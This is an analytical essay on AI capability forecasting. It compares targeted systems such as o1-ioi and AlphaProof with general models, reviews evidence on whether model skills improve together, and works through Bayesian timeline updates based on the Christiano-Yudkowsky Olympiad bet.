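o1-ioi competed live and scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. Choosing randomly among its programs would have averaged 156 points, so the selection procedure added nearly 60. Gold required about 360 points, and o1-ioi would have scored 362 with 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50. This means it had often written a good enough program but failed to select it.

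OpenAI later tried the same problems on o3, the model that went on to break the ARC records. o3 wrote 1,024 programs for each whole problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computing power. This scored 395.64, above the gold threshold. o3 used some checks it had developed itself in place of the engineers' procedure. When it was hard to tell whether a program was right, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs.

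Ratings on Codeforces, a competition website, separate the contributions more finely:

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11% |
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, with extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2214 | 98% |
| Early version of o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

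All the targeted work added 541 points to o1's rating, and more than half of that gain came from discarding programs that failed the public tests. The next general model scored 1,051 points higher than o1 without any of that work.

This comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI tested its own models, and o3 took the IOI problems after the contest rather than during it. Memorisation is unlikely, because the problems appeared after o3's training cutoff and OpenAI searched for copies of them. More seriously, OpenAI attributes o3's improvement to further reinforcement learning, which may have included many programming problems. If so, OpenAI replaced a hand-designed procedure with targeted training, and the improvement is weaker evidence of generality than it appears.

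Performance on other tasks helps to settle this. The hand-designed selection procedure depended on public tests, so OpenAI could not have used it on HackerRank Astra, a set of software projects that has none. But the improvement in the models carried over to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software, where o3 did substantially better than o1 with no special strategy. The size of that gain is doubtful, because OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. The gain is still evidence of transfer that nobody could have expected from the selection procedure.

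Engineers have kept building targeted systems since then. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached a gold-level score on the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download. Their method generates many programs, groups them by behaviour, ranks the groups and submits in rotation, much as o1-ioi's did. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes another specialised system, with its own training data and a procedure for revising answers repeatedly, and tests it on the 2025 and 2026 contests. Several companies had claimed gold-level results with private models before Samadi and colleagues published theirs. In these cases targeted engineering helped cheaper or more open models catch up, and a forecaster who took either result as a sign of what general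 systems would do next would have been wrong about the order.

### Measuring the lag

In the table below, "None known" means no general system has publicly passed the milestone by its own reasoning. A language model that runs an existing chess program would not count, because the chess program would be choosing the moves.

| Milestone | First targeted pass | First pass by a general system | Lag |
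|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | Deep Blue, May 1997 | None known | Over 29 years so far |
| Beating one of the world's best Go players | AlphaGo, March 2016 | None known | Over 10 years so far |
| Predicting many protein structures about as accurately as experiments | AlphaFold 2, November 2020 | None known | About 6 years so far |
| About 90% on the Winograd sentences | Fine-tuned language model, November 2019 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 6 months |
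| Four problems at an IMO | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, July 2024 | Google's and OpenAI's models, July 2025, or Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 12 to 24 months |
| 213 points on the 2024 IOI problems | o1-ioi, September 2024 | o3, reported February 2025 | 5 months |
| 70% on ARC-AGI-2 | Land's harness, early 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think, early 2026 | 9 days |

Some entries depend on judgement. The IMO entry has two dates because people can disagree about whether the 2025 models were general. AlphaZero learned chess as well as Go, but DeepMind trained it separately for each game, so it doesn't count as a general successor to Deep Blue or AlphaGo.

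The lag depends just as much on the choice of threshold. If the milestone had been an IMO gold medal instead of four solved problems, the lag would have been zero, because Harmonic's formal system and the two language models reached gold at the same contest. For IOI gold, the lag would be negative, because o1-ioi fell short under the contest rules and o3 reached gold before Samadi and colleagues did.

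The table includes chess and Go because they are the standard examples in this debate, and protein folding because it was on Ngo's list of solved challenges. It includes the other four because someone recorded dates for both a targeted system and a general one. Choosing milestones this way favours short lags, since a milestone has both dates only if a general system has already reached it.

The typical lag depends heavily on these choices. Among the four milestones with a known general successor, the median is between 5 and 6 months. Among all seven, it is 12 to 24 months. Ngo's list also included StarCraft and Dota, in which targeted systems beat leading players in 2019. Neither has a known general successor, so adding them leaves five of nine milestones unmatched and raises the median to at least 6 years. Because two more milestones change the median this much, a list this short can't establish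 a typical lag.

The short lags are not independent of one another either, because they all involve language models, mostly built by a handful of companies using similar training methods over about six years. A forecaster should treat them as one or two observations about recent language models rather than four about AI in general. The long lags may partly reflect a lack of interest. Champion-level chess programs have been cheap for decades, so a company has little reason to train a general model to play that well.

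The seven cases suggest why some lags were shorter than others. Where the lag was short, the targeted system was usually a language model with extra training or a harness, as with o1-ioi and Land's system. Developers of general models were already improving the language model, and a better version could do without the additions. Deep Blue and AlphaGo had no main component that these developers were already improving. AlphaProof is an intermediate case. It contained at least one fine-tuned language model but only wrote Lean, and Epoch AI thought it plausible that Google had trained Deep Think partly on data that AlphaProof generated. If so, AlphaProof would have helped to produce its general successor.

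This explanation comes from the same few cases it explains, so it needs testing on new ones. Forecasters could record each milestone reached through targeted engineering when it happens, note whether a general model was the main component of the system that reached it, and check after one year and after three whether a general system has matched it. They would have to count the unmatched cases too.

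## Whether skills improve together or one at a time

General models have quickly matched some targeted systems, but that doesn't show that they have a general ability, because a single model could contain thousands of skills that its developers trained one at a time. The many-solutions view depends most on whether skills improve together. If training on one skill improves most of the others, general systems should overtake narrow ones long before engineers have worked through a list of 19,000 tasks. If every skill takes separate work, capability will arrive as many narrow solutions, even if one company sells them all as a single model.

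### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's original AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it learned first from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, used a single network and learned only by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level in three days and was the strongest version up to that time.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson, with whom he had argued for years about hard takeoff ("foom"), a rapid jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability, with little warning. Hanson thought this unlikely because an AI would need a great deal of knowledge about each field and many special components, which different companies would develop and sell to one another. Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo Zero had improved after its designers discarded centuries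 of human knowledge about Go, and that one laboratory had built it without a market in components. He added that in about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own practice games. He argued that if even a general AI could improve only slowly and one field at a time, a program without general ability should not have improved so fast with so little knowledge of Go.

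Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. Together, these had not produced anything like human-level AI, because most real problems need complicated combinations of tools. AlphaGo Zero was a valuable addition, but it was only one more such tool. He would estimate how much complexity a broad system needs by looking at broad systems, of which the human brain was the best example.

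The human brain is hard to use as evidence because people disagree about what made it so capable. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most parts of IQ-like tests, and better only at learning from others. McCluskey thought a large improvement in general intelligence should have been visible by that age, so he moved towards Hanson's view.

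Hanson's reply works well against the broadest version of Yudkowsky's argument, because even if AI needs thousands of components, one simple method would still solve some problems, and Go might be one of them. The reply is weaker on the value of human knowledge. Earlier game programs contained many details about their game, and AlphaGo Zero did better without them. This is some evidence that a learning method can replace detailed knowledge, at least where the program can practice as much as it needs.

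The method was tested on chess within two months. One commenter had doubted that it would suit the game, where almost any legal move may be the best and counting the pieces gives a good indication of who is ahead. DeepMind then reported that AlphaZero, a version of the same program, had beaten the leading chess program Stockfish after about a day of training. The commenter estimated that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times as much processing power, which might have been enough to explain the result. Even so, the learning method had worked on another game with little change, though the trained skill had not transferred. Yudkowsky's evidence was about how general the learning method was, while Hanson wanted to know how broad the trained system could become.

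GPT-2 and GPT-3 bear more directly on Hanson's question than AlphaZero does, because each was one trained system that could do many tasks. In a later comment, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that they also had a simple, standard design, beat many specialised programs without further training, and improved when OpenAI made them bigger. This counts against Hanson if a system's complexity lies in its design. But the complexity could instead lie in the training data, and a simple network might learn thousands of separate skills from thousands of kinds of examples.

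### Scores that rise together

If a model's skills were separate, its score on one benchmark should say little about its score on another. In practice it says a good deal. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

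expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%, and a model one unit less capable should score 12%.

Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% across those with more than 25. These figures slightly overstate how well the formula fits, because they come from the same scores used to fit it. The capability number also predicted models' time horizons, which is a better test. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The capability number accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons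 (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

Simpler statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same subject and 0.68 for pairs in different subjects, such as coding and mathematics, which is a surprisingly small difference.

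Researchers often summarise such correlations with a principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If K benchmarks all had the same correlation r with one another, the first component would capture this share:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With 15 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73 between each pair, the first principal component explains 75% of the variance in scores. With no correlation, it explains 7%. The component is calculated from the correlations alone, so a large share doesn't show what causes them.

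Published estimates of how much variation in benchmark scores a single factor explains differ widely. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds, with a related method, that one factor explains 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts an earlier study that found three factors among 29 models with another that found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variation. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to cover the full range of mental tasks.

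The common factor doesn't explain all the differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its second component, which was only borderline significant. A model scores higher on this component for doing well at computer use and other extended tasks, and lower for doing well at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness".

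*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces the single number with four axes, which cover abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, extended work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. The four axes together predicted omitted scores much better than the single number did. However, only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. The data also included human test-takers, who find abstract puzzles easy and specialist science questions hard, while many models are the opposite. Some of the extra axes may therefore describe how people differ from AI rather than how models differ from one another.

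Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rated 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, knowledge of particular fields and understanding of other minds. In the 15 models they tested, knowledge depended mostly on model size, but models that reason step by step had gained most in mathematics, logic, abstraction and social understanding. The abilities therefore formed at least two groups, which developers could improve by different means.

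### Work on every benchmark at once

Scores would also rise together if developers improved each skill separately but at the same time. Suppose a company has one team for arithmetic and another for translation, and neither team's work helps the other. Its five yearly models score 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% on arithmetic, and 10%, 30%, 45%, 70% and 85% on translation. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.997.

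Epoch AI calls the two explanations the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, each ability needs its own work, but developers work on many abilities because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

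GPT-2 will rank below a 2025 model on almost any test, so benchmarks whose results span many years tend to correlate highly with each other. Comparing models released around the same time removes part of this effect. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed scores on four benchmarks within separate periods. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer takes the drop as a sign of growing specialisation.

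The later figure is too uncertain to be strong evidence. Four models can differ along at most three independent dimensions, so even if the benchmarks were unrelated, the first component would explain at least a third of the variation, and usually much more. Krakauer himself says there are too few models to confirm a second factor.

Even in a large sample of models from the same month, scores on different skills could be correlated because some companies spend more on all of them. A company with ten times the budget can afford ten times as much work on both arithmetic and translation, so its model would lead on both. To distinguish general ability from separate work on each skill, researchers would have to know how much each company had spent on each one, and companies don't publish that.

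Anthropic had concentrated on coding and extended tasks, and its models were not as good at advanced mathematics. This pattern, called Claudiness, is modest evidence for the contingent world, in which skills improve one at a time. If one ability governed all skills, concentrating on coding should have helped with mathematics too. Epoch AI updated slightly on this but said it was not strong evidence.

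### Experiments on transfer

An experiment can avoid the confusion by training a model on one skill and measuring the others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen3-14B-Base, an openly available language model not yet trained as an assistant. They trained separate copies on the same mathematics problems, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce a larger model's solutions, limited to those with correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded when the answer was right.

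| Benchmark | Subject | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | Competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
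| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning both greatly improved the model's mathematics. Its programming score rose by almost 11 points with reinforcement learning but fell by almost 8 with supervised fine-tuning, which also cut its score for following instructions by 27 points. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations and choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, and they think this damaged skills it already had. They saw a similar difference between the methods in more than 20 existing models, most of which had not carried their gains in mathematics over to other fields.

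A failure of transfer therefore doesn't prove that two skills are unrelated, since the training method may have caused it. A gain doesn't always show that training on one skill improved another, either. The planning score rose from 10.7% to more than 65% with either method, and part of that rise may have come from learning to finish an answer in the form that the scorer expected. The gains from reinforcement learning ranged from less than a point on instructions to more than 50 points on planning.

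In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on one of six subjects at a time: mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. With 1,000 questions per subject, training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Developers rely on mathematics more than any other subject for this kind of training, but it was among the least useful for improving scores in the other subjects.

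Yang and colleagues then built a training schedule that favours subjects likely to help the rest. Each training step moves the model's internal settings in some direction. If a step g improves one subject, and g′ is the direction that would improve another, then to a first approximation:

reduction in error on the other subject ≈ step size × (g · g′)

The product g · g′ is large when the directions agree, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. In tests on two small models, choosing subjects partly by this measure raised average scores by 1.6 to 2.8 points over other schedules. The measured agreement between subjects was always small, which suggests that most of each step did not help the other subjects. Random noise in the training steps would also make the agreement look small, so this is weak evidence that the skills are separate.

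*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result for mathematics. Training on mathematics helped every other subject, including a gain of 25.9 points on general reasoning, while training on database queries lowered mathematics by 4.0 points. These figures are changes in a lower bound on accuracy, not in measured scores, and the paper covers a different set of subjects. Because the results conflict, a forecaster can't assume that training on mathematics generally transfers well or poorly to other subjects.

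*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about such experiments. The researchers trained models on ordinary chat requests, with a second AI model scoring the quality of their answers. The models improved at mathematics and code nearly as much as they did after training on mathematics itself. Chat requests contain little mathematics, so the models had probably learned most of it already, and the training made them better at using it. Training with automatic answer checks, by contrast, brought only limited gains on open-ended requests.

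The experiments show that skills are only partly separate. They don't show how far this holds for the largest models, since Huan's group, Yang's group and *Where and What to Reward?* all used models with at most 14 billion parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. They also tested models mostly on questions that could be answered in one attempt, so the results don't show whether training an agent to prepare tax returns would help it manage a building project.

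### Paying for one skill at a time

AI companies pay large sums for training material in particular fields, so they seem to be acting as if transfer between skills were limited. Much of this material consists of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. Each task in it would pair an instruction, such as "summarise revenue by region", with a program that grades the result.

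Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, found typical prices of $200 to $2,000 a task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a complex product like the messaging program Slack. They also cite a press report that in 2025 Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Suppliers' revenues are similar in size. Dataconomy's *AI labs invest in RL environments for autonomous agents* (2025) reports revenue of $1.2 billion in the previous year for Surge, which sells human-labelled data and has since set up a unit to build environments. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, an interviewer says that annualized revenue at Mercor, another supplier, went from $1 billion to $2 billion in about four months. The figure is unaudited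 and comes from the investment firm's own event.

The whole $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, or about 26 for each of the 19,000 task statements in O\*NET. At $200 each, it would buy about 260 per statement. A company could therefore afford to train a model separately on roughly every listed task in the American economy, although 26 examples might be far too few for a difficult task.

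Critics infer that these models have little general ability. Thane Ruthenis makes this argument in a comment on *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). He compares the spending to that on the expert systems of earlier decades, for which programmers interviewed specialists and wrote down their rules. The most ambitious, Cyc, took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to collect 30 million statements about the world. Its builders hoped it would begin to learn on its own once it had enough of them, but it never did. Ruthenis thinks AI companies are repeating this approach with examples instead of rules. He expects the result to imitate general intelligence well only at an impractical scale, though he gives a roughly 20% chance that language models will become transformative or catastrophic anyway.

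The spending is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies would buy much of this material even if their models had strong general ability. An intelligent new employee still has to learn a firm's accounting software, since reasoning alone won't reveal where the export button is. A company that sells AI to accountants will therefore pay for its models to practice with that software. The sums are also small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

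The number of training examples needed for each additional skill would be better evidence of whether skills improve together than the total number. If a model learns skills separately, the thousandth should need about as many examples as an equally difficult tenth, but if the skills have a common basis, later ones should need fewer. Companies could measure this from their own training records, but none has published the figures. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks don't transfer as well to other abilities, which suggests that companies consider transfer when deciding what to buy.

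### Generality from many separate skills

One reply to Ruthenis is that training on enough separate skills may produce generality. A network with limited capacity can't store a full procedure for each of a million tasks. It does better in training if it learns steps that many tasks share, such as checking an answer or breaking a problem into parts, and it can then use those steps on a task it has never seen. Cyc had no such pressure, because people added each statement by hand and nothing made the program replace a thousand special rules with one general rule.

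There is some evidence that this happens. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher whom Barber and Denain quote, observed that language models trained on many kinds of checkable task develop strategies that look like reasoning to people, without anyone programming them in. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training on a random mixture of all six subjects gave better results on every subject than training on any single one. But the mixture included questions from every subject tested, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn a sixth subject from training on the other five.

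If this reply is right, companies might pay for skills one at a time until the collection was broad enough to handle most new tasks, and could then stop buying. The many-solutions view would correctly describe how companies built the system but be wrong about the result. Epoch AI describes the opposite possibility, in which companies get very far by training on as many kinds of task as they can but still have to pay for every gain on every benchmark.

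The simplest way to tell these apart is to vary the number of skills in training and test on skills left out. A laboratory could train three copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total number of examples, and then test them all on the same 50 kinds that none of them had trained on. If training on more kinds of task makes a model more general, the copy trained on 1,000 should do best by a clear margin.

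### First scores on unfamiliar tasks

Outsiders can't retrain the leading models, but they can write new tasks and record how models do on the first attempt, before any developer has had a chance to prepare. The three hypotheses predict different results:

| Hypothesis | First scores on unfamiliar tasks | Effect of training on more unrelated skills |
|---|---|---|
| One shared ability | Good in models that do well elsewhere | Small, unless the training improves the shared ability |
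| Many separate skills | Poor until developers prepare for the task | Little or none |
| Generality from many skills | Poor in narrowly trained models and good in broadly trained ones | First scores rise as the range of skills grows |

Epoch AI suggests a version of this test in which researchers find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the general capability factor. Without access to the training data, though, outsiders can't be sure what is unusual for a model. Published benchmarks are also a biased sample, because those on which the best models do badly attract more attention, and many designers discard tasks that current models can already do. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, models scored below 1%, which showed that strong results elsewhere did not carry over to its games. Those scores can't show how often that would happen with tasks that weren't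 selected for being hard.

A low first score can come from a badly written test as well as from a lack of general ability. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, cites experiments in which language models planned how to rearrange coloured blocks. When researchers replaced the familiar words with misleading or meaningless ones, even the largest models failed almost completely, which suggested that they had relied on similar examples in their training text. The author later noted that the substitutions were unfair, since they made objects "feast" on each other and used strings of random letters that people would struggle to follow. OpenAI's o1-preview then did much better on both versions, which the author took as substantial evidence that language models can reason generally.

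Zhou and colleagues predict more precisely whether a model will answer a new question correctly. They rate each question by the abilities it requires and each model by the abilities it has. If a model has ability levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. Their predictions were better than those of rival methods on tasks and benchmarks they had held out, which would be surprising if every task needed its own skill. But the questions came from existing benchmarks, and developers may have prepared for many of them. One of their scales, "atypicality", measures how unusual a question is and could help testers choose questions that models are unlikely to have seen.

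A fair test would fix the tasks before anyone ran a model on them and report every result. Suppose researchers write 20 varied tasks and compare two models released in the same month, one with a clearly higher capability index than the other. If the models have a shared ability that underlies their skills, the higher-rated one might do better on a new task 85% of the time. If their skills are separate, its lead on known benchmarks would help little on new tasks, and it might do better 55% of the time. Assuming the tasks are independent, 16 wins out of 20 would favour shared ability by a likelihood ratio of about 13 to 1, while 12 wins would favour separate skills by about 35 to 1.

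The researchers could use each task for this purpose only once, because a company that had seen it could train on similar ones. They would need 20 new tasks to repeat the trial with the next generation of models.

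## What the two views imply for timelines

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano explained in advance how a milestone would change his timelines, which most forecasters do only after AI has reached it. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he recorded a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and said how a win would change his mind.

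### A bet on the Olympiad

Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad could win gold within the contest's time limits. Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano thought a win might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He would raise his probability somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems.

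Google's and OpenAI's models reached gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad but did not solve problem 6. A prediction market on the question resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and a commenter reports that Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years. He usually counted problem 6 as the hardest, but he chose problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, AlphaProof solved an algebra problem 6 that only five students had solved. But problem 3 was combinatorics that year, so it counted as the hardest, and AlphaProof didn't solve it. Christiano had worried that computers could grind through some kinds of problem without much insight, as AlphaProof did with problem 6.

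Moving from 25% to 40% changes the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano gave a gold medal a likelihood ratio of 2. If we treat his 8% as exact, he thought gold was about 13% likely if transformative AI would arrive by 2040 and about 6% likely if it wouldn't. Four years without gold would have lowered his probability of transformative AI by 2040 only to about 24%, because he already expected no gold.

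A surprising result doesn't always justify a larger update than an expected one. One early trader in the prediction market bet the probability of gold down from 58% to 40%. A forecaster who gave gold a 50% chance but shared Christiano's starting point of 25% and his likelihood ratio of 2 would also have moved to 40% after a win, but four years without a win would have moved them down to 10%.

Christiano also said that the bet mostly tested one intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. He thought a win would have little bearing on deep facts about intelligence. He also thought it would be poor evidence about whether to extrapolate trends, because theorem proving hardly had a trend, and about whether progress is steady in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

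The terms of the bet did not require a general system. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar contest pointed out that five of the six problems in 2015 suited specialised methods. A dedicated program might have scored 35 points on them without coming close to solving the sixth. Christiano found this quite plausible. Yudkowsky could therefore have won through a collection of equation solvers, and Christiano's likelihood ratio had to account for that possibility along with more impressive ones. Language models writing proofs in prose were better evidence of general capability than the solvers would have been, which gave Christiano reason to update by more than he had planned, although their failure to solve problem 6 was a reason to update by less.

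Christiano's timelines had also shortened before the medal. In his introduction to an earlier interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel gave them as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. Those figures may refer to a different level of capability. But if they are comparable, other evidence had already led Christiano to update as much as he had planned to for a gold medal. Some of that evidence probably also made the medal more likely, in which case much of what the medal showed was no longer new to him by 2025.

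His later statements go much further. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) quotes a March 2026 passage in which he wrote that AI was around the 90th percentile of his 2021 timelines and that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends. In November, he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He named two recent developments as large updates: how well AI now did at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and a report by Anthropic and the research organisation METR on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own progress.

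### A calculation with three hypotheses

Christiano's planned update was about when AI would arrive. A forecaster who also wants to allow for the many-solutions view needs a hypothesis about the form it will take. In this illustration, general capability means the ability to do most human intellectual work, whether with one system or with many, and there are three possibilities:

- ***Soon***: general capability is near, and a single general system will provide it.
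- ***Distant***: general capability is far off, and narrow solutions don't add up to it.
- ***Piecemeal***: general capability will arrive as many narrow solutions together.

All the numbers are invented:

| | Soon | Distant | Piecemeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the hypothesis | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance of general capability within ten years | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of a cheap targeted pass | 50% | 30% | 60% |
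| Chance of a costly targeted pass | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of a pass by a general system | 40% | 5% | 10% |

The last three rows are about different milestones, so they don't have to add up to 100%. Before any pass, the overall chance of general capability within ten years is:

(0.3 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 0.37

Now suppose that somebody passes a milestone with a cheap targeted solution. The forecaster multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance of such a pass if that hypothesis is true:

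Soon: 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15

Distant: 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

Piecemeal: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

These add up to 0.42. Dividing each of them by 0.42 gives new probabilities of 36% for Soon, 36% for Distant and 29% for Piecemeal. With these in place of the old ones, the chance of general capability within ten years is 44%. The same steps give the other rows below, each starting from the original probabilities:

| Evidence | Soon | Distant | Piecemeal | General capability within ten years |
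|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 20% | 37% |
| Cheap targeted pass | 36% | 36% | 29% | 44% |
| Costly targeted pass | 44% | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Pass by a general system | 73% | 15% | 12% | 65% |

The cheap and costly passes have the same effect on the timeline, although the cheap one makes Piecemeal more likely and the costly one makes it less likely. The chance of general capability within ten years is 40% under Piecemeal, close to the overall 37%, so a change in the probability of Piecemeal hardly changes the overall figure.

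Cost matters more to someone with a definite opinion about how quickly narrow solutions will accumulate:

| Chance within ten years if Piecemeal is true | Before any pass | After a cheap targeted pass | After a costly targeted pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 35% | 41% |
| 40% | 37% | 44% | 44% |
| 80% | 45% | 55% | 49% |

A forecaster who thinks the pieces will take decades should expect AI sooner after an expensive success than after a cheap one, because the cheap success is evidence for a slow route. Which view is right depends partly on how much work AI has to cover, since in the earlier estimate for American jobs, the hardest 1% of tasks took about ten times as long as all the others.

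### When the timeline should not move

On the strictest version of the low-evidence view, a targeted pass shouldn't change the timeline at all. In the original example, a cheap pass has this result if its chance under Soon is 28.6% instead of 50%. The probability of general capability within ten years then stays at 37%, but the probability of Piecemeal still rises from 20% to 34%, so the forecaster learns about the form of general capability but not its date. If the chance of a pass under Soon is only 20%, the pass lengthens the timeline slightly, and the probability of general capability within ten years falls from 37% to 34%.

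If general AI were near, general models might often reach a milestone before targeted systems do. The nine-day gap between Land's ARC harness and Gemini 3 Deep Think is therefore a reason to take a figure that low seriously.

The timeline forecast also stays at 37% if the chance of a cheap targeted pass remains 50% under Soon but rises from 30% to just over 50% under Distant. The higher figure for Distant is a natural assumption when few people have tried to reach the milestone, because the first serious attempt may well succeed however far off general AI is.

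Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) argued about one such case, EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky at first thought it contradicted Christiano's expectation of fairly steady progress. One estimate then put its improvement over MuZero, an earlier DeepMind program, at about four times, and Christiano replied that DeepMind hadn't designed MuZero to learn from so little data. He said the probability of a jump depends on how fast progress had been, how many people had worked on the problem, and how targeted the old and new projects were at the measure in question. He also wanted to count the many occasions when a new system beat the old record only modestly.

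Yudkowsky answered that general AI might come from a line of research that few people had pushed hard. If so, sudden success on a neglected problem could resemble the event that forecasters are trying to predict. Christiano was confident that far more work would go into anything close to transformative AI than had gone into the language models of 2021. Language models have since attracted enormous investment, so he turned out to be right about the amount of work. Passing an obscure benchmark through targeted engineering is therefore less informative about general AI than it would be if a small project might produce general AI.

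### Several passes with one cause

A forecaster who applied the calculation for a milestone passed through targeted engineering five times in a row would lower the probability of Distant from 50% to 5% and raise the chance of general capability within ten years from 37% to 53%. These updates are correct only if, under each hypothesis, one pass doesn't make the others more likely.

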